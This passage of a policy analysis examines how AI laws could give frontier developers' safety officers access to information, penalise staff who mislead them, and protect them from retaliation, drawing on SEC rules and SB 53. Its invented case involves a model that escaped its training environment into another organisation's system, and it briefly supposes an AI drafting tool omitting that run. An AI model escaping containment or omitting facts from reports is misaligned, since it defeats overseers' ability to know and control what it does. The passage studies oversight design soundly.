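Companies that have not signed the Code must show by other adequate means that they comply. Meta declined to sign in 2025, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission has said that it may send non-signatories more requests for information, and that these companies could compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the differences. In such a comparison, a non-signatory with no rule giving its safety or risk officer access to information would have to explain the omission, but it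 could point to another measure that it believed served the same purpose.

### American access rights for outsiders

American legislators have written much more precise access clauses, but these clauses cover people outside the company. Illinois's SB 315 gives access to outside auditors. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* groups SB 315 with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as closely related state laws on frontier safety.

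The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require two kinds of outside reviewer for frontier AI developers. A "large" developer would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the government. The verifier would report at least every six months and would judge whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate, which the auditor need not do.

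Both reviewers would get timely access to the materials, records, personnel and systems reasonably necessary for their work. The company could restrict how they handle what they see, for instance by making the auditor read documents on its premises or by forbidding note-taking. It would have less freedom to restrict the verifier. Security measures would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier's report would have to describe any material limit on access. The report would go to the company and, at the same time, to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post.

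A company that refused access would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation, and a court could order it to comply. This is the only text considered here that covers all five questions in some detail. A verifier locked out of the same log as the safety officer could report the refusal to the government, which could lead to fines.

The verifier has access only "upon request", which is the weak point. If the verifier determines, in light of new information, that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the bill requires a supplemental report within seven days, but it does not require the company to send the verifier that information. A company must respond to the verifier's recommendations and may not misrepresent or omit anything material in its formal reply. Even so, a discarded training run could remain in the company's files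 until someone outside thought to ask about it, which verifiers may learn to do if they review several companies.

### What the bill would do for internal officers

The bill as introduced gives internal officers no right of access to information. The closest provision is the annual audit requirement, under which the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework. An auditor could reasonably find that an officer who cannot open the training logs is poorly empowered, and the company would then have to publish that criticism, subject to permitted redactions. But the bill sets no standard for empowerment, so another auditor might accept an organisation chart as sufficient evidence of it.

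The government could do more by regulation. The U.S. House of Representatives text would give the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. These requirements must address the internal governance practices companies use to implement the frameworks. A rule giving the responsible officer direct access to specified records seems to fit within that power, though the bill does not require the Under Secretary to write one.

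The bill's future is uncertain. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), it has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July 2026. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" but asked for further improvements to the text.

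Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democrat, has since been revising it. On 19 November she released a summary of a new version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was still unpublished ten days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that the revision would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Jay Obernolte, the leading Republican, had not endorsed the changes.

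None of these reported changes would give an internal officer access to information. The duties on AI-driven research could help indirectly, because a company that must disclose and audit that work has to keep better records of it, which the officer would want. The company would still decide whether officers could see them.

The change to state law could matter more. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. An internal access right does not clearly fall under any of these, but a company could have argued that it was a form of transparency. If more protective state laws survive, as they would under the November version, California or Illinois could add such a right with less risk of losing that argument.

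Any version that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Crowell & Moring expects them to press for frontier safety legislation, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain with a Republican in the White House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

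### Graded access for internal auditors

Giving detailed access to outsiders but none to employees is somewhat odd. Gomez and colleagues rate full outsourcing as the riskiest way to staff an audit for information security, because sensitive data has to leave the company. They rate an in-house team as the safest, because its members already work inside the company's security systems. The same is true of a safety officer. Legislators presumably chose outsiders because they value independence, and perhaps because they assumed that employees already had the access they needed.

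Internal auditors traditionally have unrestricted access, and the Institute of Internal Auditors expects this in its standards. Gomez and colleagues think this needs adapting for frontier developers, where a leaked model could do great harm. They propose access that varies with the type of information and the auditor's task.

| Type of information | Examples | How the auditor would get it | What an audit loses without it |
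|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, safety policies | Ordinary company systems | The ability to plan an audit or judge who is accountable |
| Procedural | System documentation, evaluation methods | Ordinary access under a confidentiality agreement, with limits on handling | The ability to judge whether a safeguard is well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records, internal messages | Controlled access, with supervised review of messages | Evidence that staff follow the procedures in practice |
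| Technical | Model weights, system logs, raw evaluation results | An isolated environment, for a limited time and with monitoring | Most direct evidence about the model itself |

Generalist auditors would see governance documents, and only technical specialists would see weights, attack-test logs and forensic records of security incidents. The specialists would work in a clean room, a virtual desktop cut off from outside networks, with the clipboard, external drives and screen capture disabled. The company would log everything they did. To see the most sensitive material, such as the keys that encrypt a model's weights, the specialists would have to go to a secure room at headquarters.

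OpenAI let Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, read the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models for a fixed period and at a capped rate. Apollo could look for signs of scheming without being able to copy the reasoning in bulk.

The proposal also deals with refusals without relying on a regulator or a fine. Auditors distinguish "reasonable" assurance, which requires sufficient evidence, from "limited" assurance, which can rest on less. If the company cannot provide technical access even under these controls, the auditor should give only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion. Directors who wanted a firmer conclusion would then know what evidence was missing and could order the company to release it.

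This idea is harder to apply to an officer who approves models, because an auditor can publish a qualified opinion, but a model is either in use or it isn't. The officer could instead give a narrower approval until the missing records arrive, such as for twenty engineers rather than the whole company, or without internet access. This would give the team that holds the records a reason to produce them quickly.

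Audits are also slow. The paper's sample audit plan allots 100 days of work to an audit of cyber capability evaluations, and even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, while the paper puts major model releases roughly 110 days apart. Audits at that pace can show whether the officer usually gets the information they need, but they come too late to correct most individual approvals, so the officer needs their own standing access.

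The checks that the paper suggests for auditors would suit an officer too. One compares cryptographic fingerprints to confirm that the model in use is the one that passed its safety tests. Another searches the version history of the training code for undocumented changes. These checks do not depend on a colleague's account, and an officer with the right tools could run them before each decision. Auditors could also search board minutes for cases in which the company went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns.

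### The approval example under a right to ask

In the invented case, the training lead left out the discarded run in which the model reached another organisation's computer system, and the officer then approved the model for internal use.

The right in Article 22 to access all relevant information would probably change nothing for this officer. They still wouldn't know that the run exists, so they would ask the same questions as before, and nobody would refuse a request.

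A standard list of questions that the officer asks about every model would help. One could be "Which other runs did you make, and why did you stop them?" This takes seconds to ask, and the officer doesn't need to suspect anything to ask it. A lead who had left out a run in good faith would then mention it, while one who wanted to hide it would have to lie. Lying is riskier than staying quiet and easier to prove, which matters for the penalties discussed in the next section.

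Direct access to systems works better still, because the officer doesn't have to rely on the answer. Suppose the company's register shows forty training runs for this model and its predecessors, nine of which stopped early. The discarded run has the note "network fault, fixed". An experienced officer might open that one, since a network fault in a closed environment should not involve anyone else's computer. A less experienced officer with one afternoon to check all nine might accept the note. An officer who does open the entry will need the network logs, which may be gone. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar problem in their sample audit finding, where a company deleted key incident data under its normal retention schedule before anyone could investigate. An access right therefore needs a rule on how long the company must keep records of discarded runs.

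The security team might also refuse to release the logs because they contain details of the company's defences. A company rule could require any refusal to be in writing, signed by a senior executive and delivered within a day, and could suspend the approval until the matter is settled. The officer would then have some leverage even if no regulator heard about the dispute.

### The approval example under a duty to tell

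A duty to tell starts earlier, with the people who saw the run. How well it works depends mostly on the wording.

Suppose the rule requires staff to tell the officer about "any matter relevant to safety". The lead who honestly attributed the escape to a badly configured network doesn't think it is relevant to safety, so they say nothing and believe they have complied. The GDPR's duty to involve the officer has a similar weakness. The company here did involve the officer in the decision in good time, but the officer didn't know the fact that mattered.

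The rule could instead list events that must be reported: any run that the team stopped or discarded because of the model's behaviour, and any connection from a closed environment to an outside system, whatever its apparent cause. The lead would no longer have to judge whether the event matters. Because the model connected to another organisation's computer, the lead would have to tell the officer, and could include the theory about the network in the same message. Reporting here depends mainly on the second trigger, because a lead who blamed the network would not think that the run had stopped because of the model's behaviour.

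The duty to notify the officer should require notice within a day of the event, while the logs still exist. If notice is due only when the team seeks approval, the lead may have forgotten a run from three months earlier, or the engineer who understood it may have left. The duty should also bind everyone who knows about the event, because a rule that binds only the lead fails if the lead doesn't report it. Better still, the company's systems could notify the officer automatically when they detect an outside connection.

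A duty to notify the officer of events such as stopped training runs could produce too many notices. Large developers stop runs for many routine reasons, including hardware failures and coding mistakes, and an officer who receives fifty notices a week may start skimming them. The list of events that require notice therefore has to be short, and it should be revised as the company learns which notices mattered. A short list will miss events that nobody foresaw, so the officer still needs the right to search for information. The two rules work best together, because the officer can use the notices to decide where to look and the access right to check whether the explanation is true.

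The incident rules in American law require companies to tell a government official. SB 53's rule probably doesn't cover the run, mainly because nobody was hurt. The U.S. House bill does not require an injury. It lists "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, without defining the phrase, and would give the company 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has happened. A model that left its closed environment and entered someone else's system would have a fair chance of qualifying. The company would probably involve the officer in preparing the report, although the bill doesn't require it. However, the lead's network theory could persuade the company that it had nothing to report.

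A lead can still omit the run on purpose despite a duty to tell, but they would then be breaking a specific rule that every engineer on the team knows about. The company would have to prove only that the lead knew about the connection and did not report it, not what the lead thought about the run's importance.

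## Penalties for misleading or withholding information from an officer

A duty to tell the officer about certain events works only if breaking it has consequences. The closest precedent in finance is Rule 38a-1(c) of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It forbids the people who run a mutual fund to coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence the fund's chief compliance officer (CCO).

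### Rule 38a-1(c) and its origin

The rule binds every officer, director and employee of the fund, its investment adviser (the firm that chooses its investments) and its principal underwriter (the firm that sells its shares), along with anyone acting under their direction. In FindLaw's copy of the rule, none of them may "directly or indirectly take any action" to influence the CCO in these ways in the performance of the CCO's duties under Rule 38a-1. Because the rule bans taking action to mislead, it seems to cover failed attempts. The clause does not mention intent or whether the falsehood must be important.

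A fund's compliance policies must also cover its administrator and its transfer agent, which keeps the register of shareholders, but the clause binds their staff only when they act under the direction of someone it names. An AI law that copied the wording would probably leave out contractors who run a developer's tests and partners that deploy its models, as Microsoft did in India.

The SEC adopted the rule in December 2003, during a scandal over favoured investors who traded fund shares at other shareholders' expense. *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers*, the document that adopted the rule, reported that executives had overruled their compliance staff for business reasons. Some advisers let valued clients continue harmful short-term trading after compliance staff and portfolio managers had pointed it out. Fund boards often did not hear about such conduct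 because compliance information reached them through the adviser's management.

The SEC added the ban on undue influence after its original proposal. It had asked whether the CCO should have to be a senior manager, who would be harder to intimidate. Several respondents said that in some organisations it is very difficult to tell who is a senior manager. So the SEC described the authority a CCO must have, and made it unlawful to exert undue influence on one. It wanted to protect CCOs from firms "seeking to conceal their or others' non-compliance" with securities law.

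The protection covers only the fund's own CCO. In the same document, the SEC required investment advisers to appoint a CCO but included no equivalent clause for that officer.

### The Johns case

The SEC did not bring a case under the clause for almost ten years. Carl Johns was a portfolio manager at Boulder Investment Advisers in Colorado, where staff needed the CCO's approval before making personal trades. Between 2006 and 2010 he made about 850 such trades, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Issues First Order Enforcing Rule Against Misleading Chief Compliance Officers* (2013). He failed to get approval for about 640 of them, including at least 91 in securities that the firm's funds held or were going to buy.

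To hide this, Johns deleted holdings from brokerage statements, backdated trade confirmations and forged approvals from the CCO (SEC, 2013). In late 2010 the CCO noticed irregularities in his documents and began asking questions. He told her that he had closed certain brokerage accounts, but they were open and he was still trading through them. He also went into the paper file and altered statements he had already submitted.

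In August 2013 Johns settled without admitting or denying the findings. He gave up $231,169, paid $23,889 in interest and a $100,000 penalty, and accepted a bar from the securities industry for at least five years.

Morgan Lewis reports that the SEC based the Rule 38a-1(c) finding on Johns's untrue statements about the accounts and his tampering with the compliance files. Other rules on personal trading covered the unreported trades and the false reports, so he would have faced sanctions even without the clause. The clause let the SEC treat deceiving the CCO as a separate violation.

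The case offers limited guidance for AI. Johns forged documents and lied when asked directly, so the SEC did not have to decide whether a person can mislead a CCO by staying silent. His deception also worked for about four years, and the CCO uncovered it only because she could examine the altered documents.

The SEC doesn't seem to have publicised another case under Rule 38a-1(c) since, although one could be among several charges in a single order. It's unclear why cases are so rare. The clause may deter people, most deceptions may go unnoticed, or the SEC may prefer to charge whatever the deception was meant to hide.

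### The 2023 version for swap dealers

In June 2023 the SEC still adopted a nearly identical clause, Rule 15fh-4(c), for the CCOs of firms that deal in security-based swaps, which are derivatives tied to particular securities or loans. The SEC announced it together with new rules against fraud in that market (SEC, 2023).

The SEC had considered and rejected the same idea in 2016, when it decided that the board's control over a CCO's pay and removal was enough to make the CCO independent. By 2023 it had changed its mind, reasoning in the adopting release that undue influence can come from people with no power over the CCO's pay or job. For example, an employee secretly building up a large position might give the CCO false documents to avoid having to report it. A training lead similarly has no power to dismiss the safety officer but controls what the officer reads.

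Three financial trade associations wanted the SEC to limit the rule to people who knowingly make untrue statements or omit material facts. They argued that staff could otherwise be liable for trivial or accidental errors. The SEC refused, and according to Skadden's *SEC Adopts Rules to Prohibit Fraud Related to Security-Based Swaps* (2023), liability under the new rule requires neither materiality nor scienter (intent to deceive, which most American courts take to include recklessness).

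The text of Rule 38a-1(c) doesn't require intent either. The SEC did find that Johns acted "willfully", but a federal appeals court held in *Wonsover v. SEC* (2000) that a person acts willfully if they intend to do the act, even if they don't know it breaks a rule.

### Other rules against deceiving auditors, officers and firms

When the SEC adopted Rule 38a-1(c), it compared the clause to Rule 13b2-2, which protects outside accountants. British law has its own offences for deceiving auditors. Two other rules are closer to the safety officer's situation because they cover deception inside a firm. One is 18 U.S.C. 1005, which makes it a federal crime to make false entries in bank records. The other is the first individual conduct rule of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

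| Rule | Who is protected | State of mind | Does silence count? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 38a-1(c) | A fund's CCO | None stated | Not mentioned | SEC |
| SEC Rule 15fh-4(c) | A swap dealer's CCO | None required | Not mentioned | SEC |
| SEC Rule 13b2-2 | Accountants auditing a public company | For improper influence, the person knew or should have known that it could make the accounts misleading; none stated for false statements | Yes, if leaving out a material fact makes a statement misleading | SEC |
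| UK Companies Act 2006, sections 499 to 501 | A company's auditor | Knowing or reckless for a false statement; none stated for failing to answer | Yes, if the auditor has asked | Criminal prosecutors |
| 18 U.S.C. 1005 | A bank, its officers and its government examiners | Intent to injure, defraud or deceive | Some courts treat a material omission from a record as a false entry | US Department of Justice |
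| FCA Individual Conduct Rule 1 | The firm, its auditors, its clients and regulators | Deliberate conduct, or conduct below a reasonable standard | Yes; the guidance covers misleading "by act or omission" | FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority |

Rule 38a-1(c) covers every employee, but Rule 13b2-2's ban on false statements to accountants applies only to the company's directors and officers, where "officers" means senior executives. Its ban on improper influence also applies to people acting under their direction. A rule drafted this way would probably not cover a training lead who lied on their own initiative.

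The Companies Act makes misleading an auditor a separate offence from failing to answer one. Section 499 entitles the auditor to require information and explanations from the company's officers and employees, among others. Under section 501, anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor a materially misleading answer can be imprisoned for up to two years. Failing to answer without delay is also an offence, unless it was not reasonably practicable to provide the information. The prosecutor does not have to show why the person stayed silent, and the maximum fine is £1,000.

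Neither offence helps an auditor who didn't know what to ask, but section 418 of the same Act does. It requires the directors' report to state that, as far as each director is aware, the auditor knows all the relevant audit information, and that each director has taken the steps they ought to have taken to make sure of this. The statement is false if a director knows of relevant information that the auditor lacks. A director commits an offence if they know the statement is false, or are reckless about whether it is, and don't take reasonable steps to stop the report's approval.

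The American bank statute has the harshest penalties, up to 30 years in prison and a $1 million fine. It is also the only rule in the table that expressly makes it a crime to try to deceive a company's own officers. But it covers only false entries in a bank's books, reports or statements, not spoken lies. An equivalent in AI law could apply to a training lead who wrote "network fault, fixed" in the company's register of runs while knowing that the model had broken out.

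The British conduct rule is the broadest. It requires only that people act with integrity, but the FCA's guidance gives misleading one's own firm as an example of a breach. The rule covers nearly everyone at a financial firm except ancillary staff, such as receptionists and caterers, and regulators can fine individuals or ban them from the industry. A similar rule would cover a lead who misleads the safety officer, the chief technology officer or the board. But it would leave staff less certain about what information they must volunteer than a rule that listed the events to report.

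### What AI law penalises

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also prohibits a large frontier developer from making such a statement about whether it is implementing or complying with its safety framework. Neither prohibition applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

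SB 53 does not specify who must receive the statement. Read literally, it could cover an email from the training lead to the safety officer, and the Act requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. However, the ban applies to statements by the developer, and an email between two employees is more naturally read as the sender's own statement than the company's. The rest of the same section mostly concerns documents the company publishes or sends to the state. A court would probably conclude that a lie told only to an internal officer does not violate the Act, though no court seems to have decided this.

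Even if a court disagreed, the lead would pay nothing. Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, and only from a large frontier developer. The Act also bans smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but sets no penalty if they do. If the internal lie did count as the company's statement, the state would be fining the company for deceiving its own safety officer, which might have little effect on the person who lied.

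New York's RAISE Act, as amended, requires developers to send the state risk summaries and incident reports much like California's. The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements in these filings, according to Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*. When the governor signed the Act in December 2025, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A lie to the officer would matter under the filing rule once it appeared in a filing.

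Under Illinois's SB 315, an outside auditor who reads the officer's file will also read the lead's summary, so the auditor could see a falsehood told only inside the company before anyone publishes it. That makes discovery more likely, but the lead also needs to face a penalty if the falsehood is discovered.

Suppose the officer in the invented case approves the model, and the company then tells California in its quarterly summary of risks from internal use that no model has left its closed training environment. That statement is false, and it is clearly the company's own. But whoever drafted it relied on the officer, who relied on the lead, and everyone except possibly the lead acted in good faith. The company could therefore claim the exception, and its claim would be stronger because the truth never reached the people who write to the state.

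The Attorney General could reply that American courts often treat what employees learn at work as known to the company, so the lead's knowledge might defeat the claim of good faith. The Attorney General could also argue that the exception requires the statement to have been reasonable. A company may find that hard to show if it let its officer rely on one person's summary, with no way to check for other runs. If courts accepted the second argument, SB 53 would give companies an indirect reason to let their officers see the training records.

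SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its published framework, including its governance practices. If a developer chose to include a rule that staff must give the safety officer complete and accurate information, a lie to the officer could put the company in breach. The company would again face the penalty, which might discourage it from including such a rule.

Older laws against misleading investors and consumers also apply only to statements made to people outside the company. Pao and colleagues describe a lawsuit against General Motors and its driverless-car company, Cruise, after a Cruise car hit a pedestrian in October 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and did not disclose the dragging. In March 2025 a federal court let key claims proceed after comparing Cruise's public statements with the fuller account in the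 regulatory record. Like the training lead's summary, Cruise's statement left out the worst part of what happened, but the people it allegedly misled were investors.

Connecticut's SB 5 requires large frontier developers to give their senior executives and directors a quarterly summary of anonymised internal reports of catastrophic risk, Pao and colleagues write. The summary covers only reports that staff choose to make, so a lead who doesn't report a run adds nothing to it.

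### A clause modelled on Rule 38a-1(c)

There seems to be no published proposal to apply a clause like Rule 38a-1(c) to AI companies. One could be quite short:

> No director, employee or contractor of a frontier developer, and no one acting under their direction, may directly or indirectly take any action to coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence a safety officer in assessing or approving a model.

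The clause would handle an outright lie well. Suppose the officer asks the standard question about other training runs, and the lead replies that there were none, much as Johns falsely claimed to have closed his accounts. The company's register of runs would contradict the lead, and the written exchange would show exactly what the officer asked.

The selective summary in the invented case is harder, because everything in it is true. American securities law distinguishes a half-truth, which misleads because of what it leaves out, from a pure omission. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that one part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. That decision concerned investors and interpreted different wording, but a lead's lawyer would surely cite it.

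Much would then depend on the summary's title. "Safety results for this model" implies a full account, so leaving out the escape probably misleads the officer. If the title were "Evaluation results, final checkpoint", the lead could argue that the summary covered what the title promised. The company could close this gap by borrowing from section 418 and having the lead sign a statement at the end of each summary, so that hiding the run would require signing something false. The lead would state that they know of no other stopped run and no connection from a closed environment to an outside system, except as listed.

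The clause may not cover an unanswered question. If the officer asks about other runs and the lead doesn't reply, it is doubtful that the lead has taken "any action". The officer knows that the answer is missing and can withhold approval, but may forget when busy or approve under pressure. The clause therefore needs a second sentence, similar to the British offence of failing to answer an auditor, requiring the lead to reply within a fixed time or explain in writing why not. The penalty should be small, since most late replies are innocent.

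An honest mistake should not violate the clause. The SEC's Rule 38a-1(c) is a poor model here because it has no intent requirement. The lead who blamed a badly configured network sent the officer a misleading summary, and since the clause has no intent requirement either, a strict enforcer could call that a violation. Adding "knowingly or recklessly", as the Companies Act does, would protect this lead. The lead would still have a duty to report listed events, such as any outside connection, and breaking that duty could carry a lesser penalty.

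Recklessness matters in the case of a different lead, who suspected that the run was important but chose not to look into it. This lead could truthfully deny knowing that the model had broken out, but an enforcer could try to show that they saw an obvious risk of misleading the officer and sent the summary anyway. An unread security alert, or a colleague's unanswered message about the other organisation's computer, would be good evidence of that.

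The word "indirectly" could cover a lie told to a colleague to keep a model from the officer, so the clause might apply to a case like the disputed legal clearance at OpenAI.

The same word would cover a lead who tells an AI system to draft the summary without the discarded run. If the system omits the run on its own and the lead signs without checking, the lead may have been reckless or merely careless, depending on what they knew about the run and the system's reliability.

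### Objections and replies

Companies can already dismiss an employee who lies to a safety officer, and that may be enough when a lone engineer lies and the managers want the truth. The case for a legal penalty is stronger when the managers themselves want the model released and would rather the officer didn't ask. A company is unlikely to discipline its chief executive for an omission that brought a launch forward, but a regulator could act against any individual the law covered.

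A penalty might also lead staff to send the officer everything. The bare clause creates little of this pressure, because someone who has told the officer nothing has usually not misled them. The signed statement creates more, because an engineer who is unsure whether an event belongs on the list will include it to be safe. It would help to keep the list short and to treat deliberate burial as misleading the officer. A lead who puts the escape on page 300 of a log, hoping nobody reads that far, is trying to deceive the officer as much as one who deletes it.

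The more serious worry is that people will be afraid to write things down. The trade associations that opposed the swap rule predicted that it would chill conversations with the CCO. The SEC replied that the rule banned coercion and deceit, and that good-faith disagreements and legitimate discussions remained lawful. This is not entirely reassuring, because the SEC had also refused to put an intent requirement into the rule, so staff have to trust the agency to enforce it sensibly.

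These penalties could deprive an officer at an AI company of valuable information. Researchers speculate in chat messages about why a model behaved oddly, and an officer can learn a lot from those messages. An engineer who fears that a wrong guess will later look like deception may phone a colleague instead. Penalizing only knowing or reckless violations would remove much of this fear. The clause could also exempt tentative opinions that staff give in good faith, much as SB 53 exempts reasonable good-faith statements. Some engineers would still write less, particularly if company lawyers advised them to be careful. This is another reason to give the officer direct access to automatically recorded logs.

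Intent remains difficult to prove, especially when a lead omits a run from a summary, because the omission creates no new evidence like the forged papers Johns left behind. The signed statement and the standard question help by producing a definite answer that someone can later compare with the records. Access logs might also show that the lead opened the file on the escape an hour before sending the summary. A civil penalty would be easier to impose than a criminal one, because the enforcer would normally have to show only that deception was more likely than not.

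Even so, a lead who had written "probably a network fault" in the register at the time would have a good defence, whether or not they believed it. An enforcer would probably lose some cases against people who did deceive the officer. The alternative is to drop the intent requirement, as the SEC did for swap dealers, but then a lead who made an honest mistake would be exposed to the same penalty as one who lied.

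## Protecting officers from dismissal and retaliation

In the hypothetical case, the officer learns of the discarded training run a week after approving the model. The officer withdraws the approval, and the company moves them to another job. Penalizing whoever hid the run does not help an officer in this position.

The law can protect an officer's reports or the officer's post. Protection for reports forbids the company to punish someone for raising a concern, and disputes about it are usually about why the company acted. Protection for the post limits who may remove the officer and on what grounds, even if the officer has never reported anything. AI law has so far dealt almost entirely with protection for reports.

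### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 added its main whistleblower rules to the state's Labor Code as section 1107.1. According to the text on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for disclosing information that shows either that the company's activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's rules for developers. The developer also may not use a contract or policy to prevent such a disclosure.

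The employee may take this information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out journalists, the public, and the California Office of Emergency Services, even though developers send their incident reports to that office. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) points out that the section doesn't make clear whether a member of Congress is a federal authority, or which Attorney General it means. The second ambiguity is probably minor, because the section lets employees use the California Attorney General's hotline.

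Employees need "reasonable cause to believe" that their information discloses such a danger or violation, but they don't have to be right. LawAI considers this test friendly to whistleblowers and consistent with older California law. Luskin is much less happy with it, because the danger must come from a risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property. Both have a point, since the law is lenient about how sure employees must be but requires them to believe the danger is extreme.

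In the hypothetical case, the officer knows that a model got into one outside computer system. A lawyer could argue that a model able to do this might do far worse next time. The company would reply that nobody was hurt and that it has fixed the network. It's hard to guess which argument a court would prefer.

The officer would be safer reporting a violation of SB 53, because a violation doesn't have to involve a death toll. If the company's published framework promises to assess every escape from a closed environment before internal use, skipping that assessment would break the framework, and a large developer that breaks its framework breaks the law. An older provision, section 1102.5, also protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a superior. The officer's protection therefore depends partly on how much the company promises in its framework.

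### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must also have a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give anyone who reports a concern monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share each report and its response with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in that report. LawAI sees this quarterly requirement as a check on the reporting process, because directors can see which concerns the company has dismissed.

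An employee needs only good faith to use the channel. However, LawAI points out that an employee who reports in good faith but without "reasonable cause" has no retaliation claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and punishes them.

Anonymity is often of little use to a safety officer. If only the officer and two engineers know about a run, a complaint about it more or less identifies its author. The channel is probably more valuable to the engineers. It is also too slow for an officer who objects to a launch planned for next week, and who will have to speak to the directors in person.

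### Proving retaliation in California

An employee who sues must first show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that the protected report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal or other harm. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons.

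Suppose the officer had also missed two deadlines. Under this test, the company would need strong evidence that the officer would have lost the job over the deadlines alone, such as proof that it had moved other managers for missing deadlines. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), which concerned similar wording elsewhere in the Labor Code, California's Supreme Court confirmed that employees do not have to prove the employer's stated reason false.

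The officer can also ask for an injunction before the case is decided. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. An injunction may be the section's most useful remedy for a safety officer, because winning the job back after two years does not help with a model the company released long ago. The company can still discipline the officer for unrelated conduct.

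According to LawAI, the California Labor Commissioner can fine an employer only up to $10,000 per violation, or 0.002 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large developer. A lawsuit could cost the company more, and the court can order it to pay a successful employee's legal fees. Luskin criticizes the section for not mentioning back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, so the first people to sue may have to argue about what they can win. She adds that California already lets employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy. Such a lawsuit might help an officer whose concern falls well short of a catastrophe.

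### People SB 53 leaves out

Luskin calls the definition of "covered employee" quite narrow, while LawAI thinks it probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way. The officer who approves models is covered on either reading, but the people who supply the officer's information may not be. An engineer who watched the discarded run but has no responsibility for risk is protected when reporting a violation of law but may not be when reporting a danger, and engineers can't always tell whether they have seen a violation or a danger.

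Companies could remove much of this doubt themselves. SB 53 already requires them to notify covered employees of their rights, either with a permanent workplace notice or in writing once a year. If a company sent the written notice to everyone on its training teams and told them it considered them covered, it would find it awkward to argue otherwise in court.

Contractors are a larger gap. LawAI notes that neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 covers them, although frontier developers often use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). A contractor who works full-time for one developer for years might persuade a court that they are really an employee. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, also think a good lawyer could make this argument for some contractors.

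The argument would not help staff at outside organisations that test models. Ganz and Koch report that legislators cut protections for these organisations from the bill at the last minute. A developer can therefore use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from taking a concern to the board or a regulator. If the evaluator found a problem that the training lead did not want to mention, the officer might never hear about it.

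### European protection since August 2026

The 2019 EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended this protection to people who report breaches of that Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel some months earlier.

The Directive protects many more people than SB 53 does. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, directors, trainees, job applicants and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, along with colleagues or relatives who might face retaliation for a report. Companies with 50 or more workers generally need an internal reporting channel, and must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People may also go straight to the authorities. They can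 go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest.

Retaliation is also easier to prove. Once a person shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court must presume the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove it had good grounds. In California, the employee must first produce evidence linking the report to the harm.

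The Directive is narrower in one respect, because it protects reports of breaches but not of dangers as such. This limit matters less because a company that ignores a serious danger may well breach its duty under Article 55 of the AI Act to mitigate systemic risks. The Directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it, and reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to occur.

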